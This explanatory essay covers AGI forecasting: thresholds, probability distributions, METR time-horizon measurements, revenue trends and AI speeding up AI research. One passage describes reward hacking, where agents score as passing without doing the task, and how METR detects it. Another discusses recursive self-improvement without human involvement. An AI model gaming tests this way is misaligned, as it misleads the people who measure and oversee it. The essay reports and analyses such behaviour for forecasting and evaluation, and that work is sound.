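# Forecasting whether AGI will arrive within a few years, and revising the forecast as evidence comes in

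## What an AGI forecast states

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that does almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Several AI companies say they intend to build it, but the idea is older than those companies. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, quotes a 1997 definition, written in the context of international security, of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could be used in place of human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

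People who study the question disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, has given 2045 as his median date for the full automation of remote work. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, uses these two forecasts to mark the ends of the debate. Part of the gap between them is real disagreement, but part arises because Amodei named the most likely years for one event, while Erdil gave the date by which a different event has a 50% chance of having happened.

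AGI forecasts can be compared only if each one states a threshold (what has to happen), a probability distribution over dates (how likely it is to have happened by each date), and the conditions under which the distribution holds. In this field, a person's "timeline" is their probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated threshold.

### Thresholds

The definition of AGI can change a forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

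Probably the lowest bar in common use is the one that the forecasting site Metaculus calls "weakly general" AI. In an early version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, the site still used the plain term AGI. A single system has to pass four tests, each easy for a typical college-educated person:

- a Turing test, in which judges converse with the system and try to tell whether it is human, at the standard of a competition called the Loebner Silver Prize
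- a score of 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs common sense to resolve
- a 75th-percentile score on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

Metaculus also has a harder question, on "general" AI. A copy of it on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, requires the system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, which includes images and audio and in which the judges actively try to identify the machine. The system must also assemble a physical model with a robot and pass a knowledge test and a coding test. In late October 2026, the median on Metaculus was September 2027 for the weak version and November 2030 for the harder one,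 about three years later.

Whether an AI passes such tests is a separate question from whether it matters to the world. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert opinion by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes problems with the definition behind Metaculus's AGI forecast. A comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a forecast by a group of experienced forecasters, explains how an adversarial Turing test can mislead in both directions. Judges might still pick out an AI by some quirk long after it has transformed the economy. An AI that fools every judge might change little, because regulation holds it back or it costs more than the people it would replace.

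Other thresholds concern work, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks several that it expects AI to cross in order. At the Automated Coder threshold, an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a higher threshold, the Superhuman AI Researcher, as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. Neither threshold amounts to AGI, because a system could reach either one and still be poor at other work, such as accounting.

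Remote work gives a broader test. In 2023 Erdil, Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo (who now works at the AI Futures Project) each forecast when AI could replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed then. Some forecasters instead use 95% of the remote labour that existed in 2022. Fixing the year matters because, as AI takes over tasks, the remote work left for people is increasingly work that AI can't do. A share measured afresh each year might therefore never reach 95%.

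80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* defines AGI even more broadly, as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, whether or not anyone does those tasks remotely. The definition doesn't specify which humans, and a system that drafts contracts better than the average person may be far worse at it than a good lawyer.

For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing survey of AI experts and successful forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute closed that gap. The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has two parts. A commercially available system must be able to outperform the 90th-percentile professional, at the 2025 standard of performance, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. And running it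 must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The hard word here is "every". A system could do 95% of all remote labour and still miss this threshold because of one occupation that it handles badly. A brilliant system that a company kept for its own use would miss it too. (In a footnote the Institute words the threshold differently, as outperforming *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a stricter standard of skill over a looser range of work.)

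The AI Futures Project sets a higher skill requirement for Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which must be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. TED-AI has no price limit, so a system could qualify as TED-AI but be too expensive to meet LEAP's definition. The group defines superintelligence, a higher level still, as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

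Ord prefers a threshold based on effects, transformative AI, which he defines as AI capable enough to change civilisation on a large scale. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chooses this threshold because it is the one that matters for planning. People want their plans to produce results before AI reaches it, and plans that mature afterwards are likely to be severely disrupted. Transformative AI has no fixed place in the ranking by difficulty, because a system that met LEAP's definition might take years to spread through the economy, while a system with major gaps in its abilities might still double the pace of research.

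Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all of UC San Diego, argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AGI is already here. In the university's account of the article, Erika Johnson describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy, the second is gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discoveries. The four academics think that the best current models meet the lower two tiers, and that the highest can't be a requirement because few humans meet it. They also think a general intelligence needn't master every cognitive task, since no individual person does.

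Much of this dispute is about which people AI should be compared with. Chen and his co-authors compare it with one person, while LEAP compares it with a strong professional in each occupation. Someone could accept the whole *Nature* article and still forecast that AI will not meet LEAP's threshold for decades.

Ord sets a slightly higher bar than the *Nature* article does, but he agrees that the matter is already debatable. He rejects the common view among commentators that the term AGI is therefore useless. He compares the situation to hikers climbing a mountain into cloud. The haze thickens gradually, so nobody can say exactly when they entered the cloud, but the idea of being "inside the cloud" is still useful for planning, and it leads them to rope themselves together. Ord concedes that such a concept helps most from a distance and much less in the boundary zone. Anyone forecasting only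 a few years ahead therefore has reason to spell out the threshold.

### Probabilities over dates

Suppose that a forecaster has chosen a threshold and gives the probabilities below. The numbers are invented, purely for illustration.

| Years from now | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Cumulative probability at the end of it | Yearly chance, if AGI has not arrived before |
|---|---|---|---|
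| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 9% | 13% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 12% | 25% | 13.8% |
| 4 | 10% | 35% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 8% | 43% | 12.3% |
| 6 | 7% | 50% | 12.3% |
| 7–10 | 17% | 67% | about 10% |
| 11–20 | 15% | 82% | about 6% |
| 21–30 | 8% | 90% | about 6% |
| Later or never | 10% | – | – |

Cumulative probability is the chance that AGI has arrived by a given date. The median is the date when it reaches 50%, here the end of year 6. The mode is the most likely single year, here year 3. Years 7 to 10 together hold more probability than year 3, but only about 4% each. The 80% interval runs from the date when cumulative probability reaches 10% to the date when it reaches 90%. In this example, that is from some point in year 2 to the end of year 30, with a 20% chance that AGI arrives outside the interval.

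The yearly chance, or hazard rate, is the probability that AGI arrives in a given year provided it has not arrived before. It equals the probability assigned to that year divided by the probability remaining at the start of it. The forecaster today gives the first three years a 25% chance in total and year 4 a 10% chance. If the first three years pass without AGI, the chance for year 4 becomes 10% divided by the remaining 75%, or 13.3%.

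This forecaster can truthfully say three things that seem to conflict. AGI could arrive next year, since the forecast gives that a 4% probability. It is most likely to arrive in three years, which is the mode of the distribution. It will probably not arrive within five years, because the cumulative probability by then is 43%, which leaves 57% for later dates and for never.

Real forecasts have the same lopsided shape. Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, as reproduced by Forethought, has its mode in 2028, but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median is 2030, and its 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement over dates comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution. Under his own distribution, people who worry about AI are right that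 it could transform the world within a few years, and more conservative people are also right that ten or twenty years is more likely than just a few.

### Conditions

Many forecasts are conditional, and people can easily leave out the condition when they repeat the date. Lifland and colleagues forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same article, they urge the industry to pause or slow down. If companies or governments took that advice and no such system arrived for ten years, the forecast would not have failed, because its condition would not have been met.

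To get the overall chance of AGI from a forecast that assumes no slowdown, a reader has to account for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of AGI by some date is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and that the chance of a slowdown is 25%. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. Two people who agree about the technology can still differ in their overall forecasts if only one of them expects governments to step in.

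LEAP's question has a different kind of condition. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave the event an 80% chance and, assuming it happens, a median year of 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the chance is about 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) and about 60% by 2065, so the date with even odds falls between those years. These figures are rough, since the medians of two separate answers don't strictly multiply. Still, quoting 2050 as the experts' median date without the condition makes AGI look several years closer than the panel's answers imply.

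### Two measures of progress

Forecasters of AGI track measures of what AI can do now, such as a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR estimates it by comparing how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, with how often the model succeeds at them. In May 2026, METR put the 80% horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, meaning that the model completes about 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person roughly three hours. The figure does not measure how long the model can run, and it does not apply to a lawyer's or a nurse's work. Forecasters usually describe the horizon's growth by its doubling time, which is how long it takes to double.

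Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score. A single benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything on it right, but a combined score allows comparisons between models from different years. No ECI score is defined as AGI, so a forecaster who extrapolates the index has to judge which score would correspond to their chosen threshold for AGI.

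## The case from continuing trends in AI performance

The most common argument for AGI before about 2030 extends recent progress a few years into the future. The version that 80,000 Hours gives comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A few known methods, together with fast-growing computing power and research effort, have steadily raised AI performance.
2. They will go on raising it for some years.
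3. If performance keeps rising at the recent rate, AI systems will become able to do most remote work.
4. So AGI before about 2030 is a serious possibility.

80,000 Hours concludes only that it is overconfident to put the chance of AGI before 2030 below 10%, and a person can agree with that while still expecting AGI later. Some doubt about a premise is compatible with this conclusion, so a critic has to show that the premise is very probably false. The argument also assumes that no regulation, agreement between companies or economic crisis slows the work.

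### The four drivers

A language model begins as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During pretraining, the network receives text and predicts what comes next, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right continuation more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the network has broad knowledge and language skill. A network with more parameters can pick up subtler patterns, but adding parameters or text requires more computing power, or "compute".

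Researchers have found that prediction error falls by a roughly constant amount each time training compute grows tenfold, a pattern known as a scaling law. Steady gains therefore need exponential growth in compute, which companies have so far supplied. According to 80,000 Hours, training compute has grown more than fourfold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance to about a third each year. Together, these increase "effective compute" twelvefold a year. Effective compute rose about 300,000-fold between OpenAI's GPT-2, which could barely string some paragraphs together, and GPT-4. At twelvefold a year, another increase of that size would take about five years from GPT-4, until around 2028.

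Developers can improve a pretrained model through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics puzzles. The model writes out a chain of reasoning, and when its answer is right, the training algorithm makes that kind of reasoning more likely in future. Before 2023 this hardly worked, because models made too many errors to reach right answers, so there was no correct reasoning to reinforce. In 2024 OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-4o into o1, which scored 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. People with PhDs in the relevant field score about the same, and GPT-4 had done little better than guessing the year before. Developers can also use the method to produce training data, by having a model attempt 100,000 problems, keeping only the correct solutions and training the next model on them.

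Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the example of choosing a new research direction. 80,000 Hours expects training on verifiable tasks to help somewhat with other tasks, because o1 improved at legal reasoning even though OpenAI doesn't seem to have trained it for that. Developers can also use AI to grade answers that no program can check.

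Another way to get better answers is to let the model reason for longer when someone uses it. GPT-4o could usefully reason for the equivalent of about a minute of human thought, and o1 for about an hour. In OpenAI's tests, o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as it thought for up to 100 times longer than normal. A user can also have a model attempt a problem a thousand times and take the most common answer. 80,000 Hours estimates that spending 100,000 times as much on a question can buy an answer about two years before it would otherwise be available. Developers can then train a new model to give those expensive answers immediately, and repeat the process with that model.

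Agent scaffolding is the software that lets a model carry out multi-step tasks. It gives the model memory and tools, feeds the result of each action back to it, and repeats the cycle until the model finishes the task or finds it impossible. An agent is the combination of a model and its scaffolding.

Tasks with many steps demand high reliability. Suppose that booking a hotel takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins the booking. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds with probability 0.9^20, or 12%. At 99% per step, the probability is 0.99^20, or 82%. A modest improvement on each step turns an agent that nearly always fails into one that usually works. Under the same assumptions, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps that an agent can complete at a given success rate. If developers keep halving the error rate at regular intervals, the length of task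 that AI can do will grow exponentially. (Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so this is a simplification.)

### How long the drivers can last

80,000 Hours expects all four drivers to keep working until at least 2028. AI companies are on track to at least triple their training compute each year until then. Amodei has projected that training a model with 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute would cost about $10 billion, a tenth of what frontier AI companies now earn in a year.

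However, two of the drivers have already changed pace. Growth in pretraining has slowed somewhat. 80,000 Hours attributes this to companies finding better uses for their compute, and notes that a larger pretraining run is the leading explanation for the unusually strong results of Anthropic's Mythos. Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it. A company can multiply a small share many times in a year or two, but once the share passes half, compute for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than total training compute. Some of the acceleration since 2024 may therefore have come from a one-time shift of compute to reinforcement learning.

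Working inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, METR examined whether AI would keep improving. AI's help with research probably accounted for much of the company's faster progress in that period. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data to another 12 months of improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It was not confident of this because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the judgement.

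For the years after 2028, the argument assumes that new sources of progress will keep replacing old ones, as they have before. When gains from pretraining seemed to be running out in 2024, reasoning models became the new source, and 80,000 Hours expects at least one more by 2030. Researchers look for new methods once the old ones bring diminishing returns, so this pattern isn't mere luck. But it is based on only a few cases, all from a time when compute and research staff were growing very fast, and limits on money, chips and electricity may end that growth around 2030.

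### Saturated benchmarks

AI models keep reaching top scores on the increasingly hard tests that researchers build. When Epoch AI first tested models on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, the best one solved about 2%. In December 2024 OpenAI claimed 25% for its model o3. In August 2025 80,000 Hours forecast that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every problem in even the hardest tier. Epoch AI now also tracks 50 research problems that mathematicians had not solved, and by that month it listed six as solved by AI.

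Progress on checkable problems has been faster than even some people who take early AGI seriously had predicted. The argument that this progress will lead to AGI is weaker. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that language models beat people on a reading comprehension test by 2018, when the models were still useless for most tasks. Forecasters also can't draw a long trend line through a series of saturated tests, because each test has its own scale.

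### How METR measures time horizons

The time horizon gets round this problem by placing tasks of every difficulty on one scale, the time that a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure:

1. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. The shortest take a person a second or so, and the longest take many hours.
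2. It pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. For some tasks it relies on an expert's estimate.
3. It runs the AI agent six times on each task.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time that people need.
5. It reads off the task length at which the curve passes through 50% or 80%.

The curve has the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is 0.5), and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h divided by 4^(1/b), so the shallower the curve, the further apart the two horizons are.

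The 50% and 80% time horizons are often far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of nearly 11. If agents made mistakes at a constant rate per step, as in the hotel example, the ratio would be only about 3. Much of an agent's success must therefore depend on something other than a task's length. METR found evidence of this in OpenAI's GPT-5 too. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

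### Horizons and doubling times so far

GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of about two seconds in 2019. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) lists METR's later values in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*: 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The Mythos preview exceeded 16 hours.

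*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November 2026, presents measurements from a new suite that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about one work week. If that figure is for 50% success, as METR's best-known figures are, it fits the earlier trend closely, because 12 hours in February, doubling every four months, comes to 40 hours by September, when Astra appeared. The results were much weaker where the work called for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

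Estimates of the doubling time depend mainly on which years they cover. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put it at about seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration since 2024. 80,000 Hours uses four months for the period since 2024. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland his from 5.5 to 4.5. Faisal relays a figure of 3.6 months from the November update.

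The data clearly favour the faster rate for the past two years, but it is less clear which rate to project forward. If a one-off shift of compute into reinforcement learning produced part of the acceleration, the doubling time may move back towards seven months. If AI takes over more of the research, the doubling time may fall below four months. Some people also expect a model that can do month-long tasks to have most of the skills it needs for year-long ones, in which case each doubling would come sooner than the last. METR keeps to a steady exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than the linear and hyperbolic curves METR tried, and because METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), strong disagreement about whether growth will be faster than exponential leads to vastly different predictions.

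### How reliable the measurements are

METR had few tasks long enough to test the limits of the best models. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. When a model solves many of the hardest tasks, almost none remain to set an upper bound on the length of task it can complete. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range equal to about 15 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on this suite were unreliable.

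Choices in the analysis also mattered more as models approached the top of the suite. In March METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. The correction equals little more than a month of progress. The 80% horizon is a better starting point for a forecast because it still lies well within the range of tasks METR had when it measured Mythos.

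Another source of error is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, then several people review the suspicious ones and correct the scores. Any cheating they miss inflates the horizon. Counting every detected cheat as a failure could make the horizon too low, if the agent could have done the task honestly. With six runs on each of 31 long tasks, a few dozen doubtful runs are enough to shift the result.

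In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin also objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it pays start each task as unfamiliar with the project as a new hire, while a professional doing similar work would already know it. If the times are all too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. A tenfold error would delay a given milestone by 13 months at a four-month doubling time and by 23 months at a seven-month one.

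### Extending the horizon trend

The calculation starts from the Mythos preview's 80% horizon, which was 3.1 hours in May 2026. A work-month is about 167 hours, or 54 times as long, so reaching it takes 5.75 doublings. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, or 645 times as long, so reaching it takes 9.3 doublings.

| Doubling time | 80% horizon reaches a work-month | 80% horizon reaches a work-year |
|---|---|---|
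| 4 months | April 2028 | June 2029 |
| 7 months | September 2029 | October 2031 |

A doubling time of 3.6 months would bring the dates in the first row forward by two to four months. Using seven months instead of four has a much larger effect: it delays the work-year date by more than two years, from before 2030 to after it.

To turn these dates into a forecast of AGI, a forecaster has to decide which horizon would be enough, and there is no agreed answer even for narrower thresholds. In early 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change brings the date forward by only about six months. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge a deeper problem, that perhaps no finite horizon on these tasks corresponds to an Automated Coder. The same doubt applies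 more strongly to AGI, because it covers far more than coding.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate has little to do with reliable performance. An 80% rate only partly answers this objection, since few employers would accept a worker who failed one task in five. METR does not measure 99% horizons, because that would require many more tasks, including very short ones. It expects 99% horizons to follow a trend similar to that of the 50% and 80% horizons. If they do, requiring more reliability would make the dates in the table later but would not change the rate of progress.

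METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth outside software, in domains such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though the horizons themselves differed greatly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some occupation is a hundredth of its horizon in software, and both double at the same rate, that occupation lags by about two years at a four-month doubling time, or four years at seven months. If the lagging occupation also improves more slowly, the gap widens every year. Second Thoughts thinks this could well happen, by analogy with manufacturing, where wind turbines have become cheaper more slowly than transistors.

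The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR has scored its tasks for messiness on a scale from 0 to 16. Second Thoughts reports that the original suite had a mean score of 3.2 and no score above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Within the suite's narrow range, METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones.

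Internal OpenAI figures offer a rough check of performance on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October thus did better than agents in March had done on tasks half as long, which suggests that the horizon at these success rates more than doubled in seven months. It is still far below the benchmark's, however, and the results at 80% success are worse. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and says it has grown much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Arguments that messy work will delay AGI start from this gap between benchmarks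 and real work.

### Extending the revenue trend

Revenue is harder to inflate than a test score, because customers stop paying for a product that doesn't help them. 80,000 Hours puts the revenue of frontier AI at about $100 billion a year, with growth of 3x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and 5.5x in 2026 up to the end of September. Reaching $10 trillion would take a hundredfold increase, or log(100) / log(g) years if revenue grows by a factor of g each year. At 3x a year, revenue would reach that level in 4.2 years, in late 2030. At 5.5x, it would take 2.7 years, until mid-2029.

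80,000 Hours thinks that AI systems earning $10 trillion a year would probably be close to AGI, meaning AI that can do most remote work, but it calls the figure an order-of-magnitude guess. A figure of $100 trillion seems too high because it nearly equals the output of the whole world economy, and $1 trillion seems too low. White-collar wages come to about a quarter of world output, or some $25 trillion. Companies adopt new technology slowly, so when AI first earned $10 trillion in a year, it could probably do much more work than customers were paying for. Automation would also lower the price of the work, so AI might replace all $25 trillion of labour and still earn $10 trillion or less.

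Revenue of that size is also possible without AGI. An assistant that made white-collar workers 40% more productive, but still needed constant human supervision, would be worth about $10 trillion a year to employers. Competition would normally stop AI companies from collecting all of that value, so revenue of $10 trillion would be evidence, though not proof, that AI was replacing workers. If the right threshold were ten times higher or lower, the date would move by about two years at 3x growth and by 16 months at 5.5x.

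A bigger weakness is that revenue can't keep growing at this rate unless AI keeps improving. 80,000 Hours accepts that growth would slow if capabilities stopped advancing, so the revenue trend assumes part of what the argument needs to prove. Lifland and colleagues forecast the Automated Coder from time horizons, from revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers, and were surprised that all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is mildly reassuring about errors in any one measure, but all three forecasts could still be wrong if progress in compute or algorithms slowed, because that would hold back all three measures at once.

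## The case from AI speeding up AI research

AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones. If that help makes research faster, AGI could arrive sooner than extrapolating from earlier years would suggest. In November 2026, METR reported that this speedup had probably begun at Anthropic, and several well-known forecasters then predicted earlier dates for AGI.

The extreme form of the process is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system develops its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic hasn't reached RSI, since its researchers remain in control and mostly use AI as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The argument for early AGI requires AI's contribution to keep growing and each gain to bring the next one sooner, but it doesn't require RSI to exist already.

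### The feedback loop

1. A company trains a model that can do some of the work of AI research, such as writing the code for an experiment.
2. Its researchers use the model and get through more experiments.
3. The experiments lead them to better algorithms and training methods, so the next model is more capable or arrives sooner.
4. The new model can do more of the research than its predecessor could, and the next cycle takes less time.

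Many useful tools reach step 3. Programmers have long used compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, to write better compilers, and no runaway process followed. People mostly disagree about step 4, and about whether the cycles keep getting shorter or soon stop shortening.

### Faster coding, faster researchers and faster progress

When someone says that AI has doubled the speed of AI research, they may mean that researchers write code twice as fast, that they get twice as much done overall, or that models improve twice as fast. One of these speedups can be several times larger than another.

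Coding has sped up the most. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude now writes much of it. The company adds that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

Researchers also have to choose questions, design experiments and interpret results. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, argues that the eightfold increase in code still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He uses standard economic models and assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In a simple model of this kind, research output rises much less than the amount of code. If code contributes a third of research output, eight times as much code doubles output (8^(1/3)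 = 2). If code contributes only a fifth, the multiplier is about 1.5. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

More direct measurements of people's output also have problems. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of past gaps between how much people thought AI helped them and how much it did. Experiments in which developers do some tasks with AI and others without it could in principle settle the matter, but METR (2026) reported in February that many developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but regards its data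 as only very weak evidence of how much.

How fast models improve depends on computing power as well as people, because researchers need it to test whether their ideas work. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers and compute for experiments matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of each. Making every researcher 1.7 times as productive then makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. For progress to be 1.7 times as fast, researchers would have to become 2.9 times as productive. Lifland and colleagues make the same general point when they call a 1.7x speedup in overall progress a much bigger deal than employees being 1.7 times as productive.

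### When the loop sustains itself

Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each doubling of a model's efficiency (the performance it gets from a given amount of compute) takes more research than the last. But each doubling also gives the company better AI to do research with. The loop keeps accelerating if the company's research effort grows by a larger factor than the amount of research needed, because each doubling then takes less time than the one before. If effort grows by a smaller factor, doublings take longer and longer, even though AI is doing more research than before.

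Let d be the factor by which the difficulty rises with each doubling, and m the factor by which research effort rises. Each doubling then takes d/m times as long as the previous one. The table below illustrates this with invented values, starting with a first doubling that takes six months.

| Rise in difficulty (d) | Rise in research effort (m) | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
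|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2 | 35% shorter | 17 months |
| 1.3 | 1.41 | 8% shorter | 42 months |
| 1.6 | 1.41 | 13% longer | 111 months |

At a constant six months per doubling, ten doublings would take 60 months.

In the first row, AI does all the research and nothing else is scarce. When efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so its research effort doubles. In the second row, the company has a fixed amount of compute for experiments, which matters as much as researchers do, so doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research effort by only √2, or about 1.41. With this constraint, the ten doublings take two and a half times as long. In the third row, new ideas also become harder to find, and the loop no longer sustains itself.

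Real companies keep buying chips and hiring staff, which would shorten all three times. But as long as people do part of the research, their limited time slows the rest, and m is smaller than it would be under full automation.

A measured speed-up therefore doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. AI could double the pace of research once without causing any further acceleration. Outsiders also have little data on the two factors. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

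### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026, after 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

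METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. Team members disagreed, and the estimate represents the view of most of them. Before investigating, METR had reason to expect a smaller speedup, because research usually brings diminishing returns and AI progress has depended on growing compute. A large acceleration would therefore normally need a remarkable increase in some other input.

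The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR varied the statistical method, the benchmarks and the models, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, but Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that nearly all of them were around 2.

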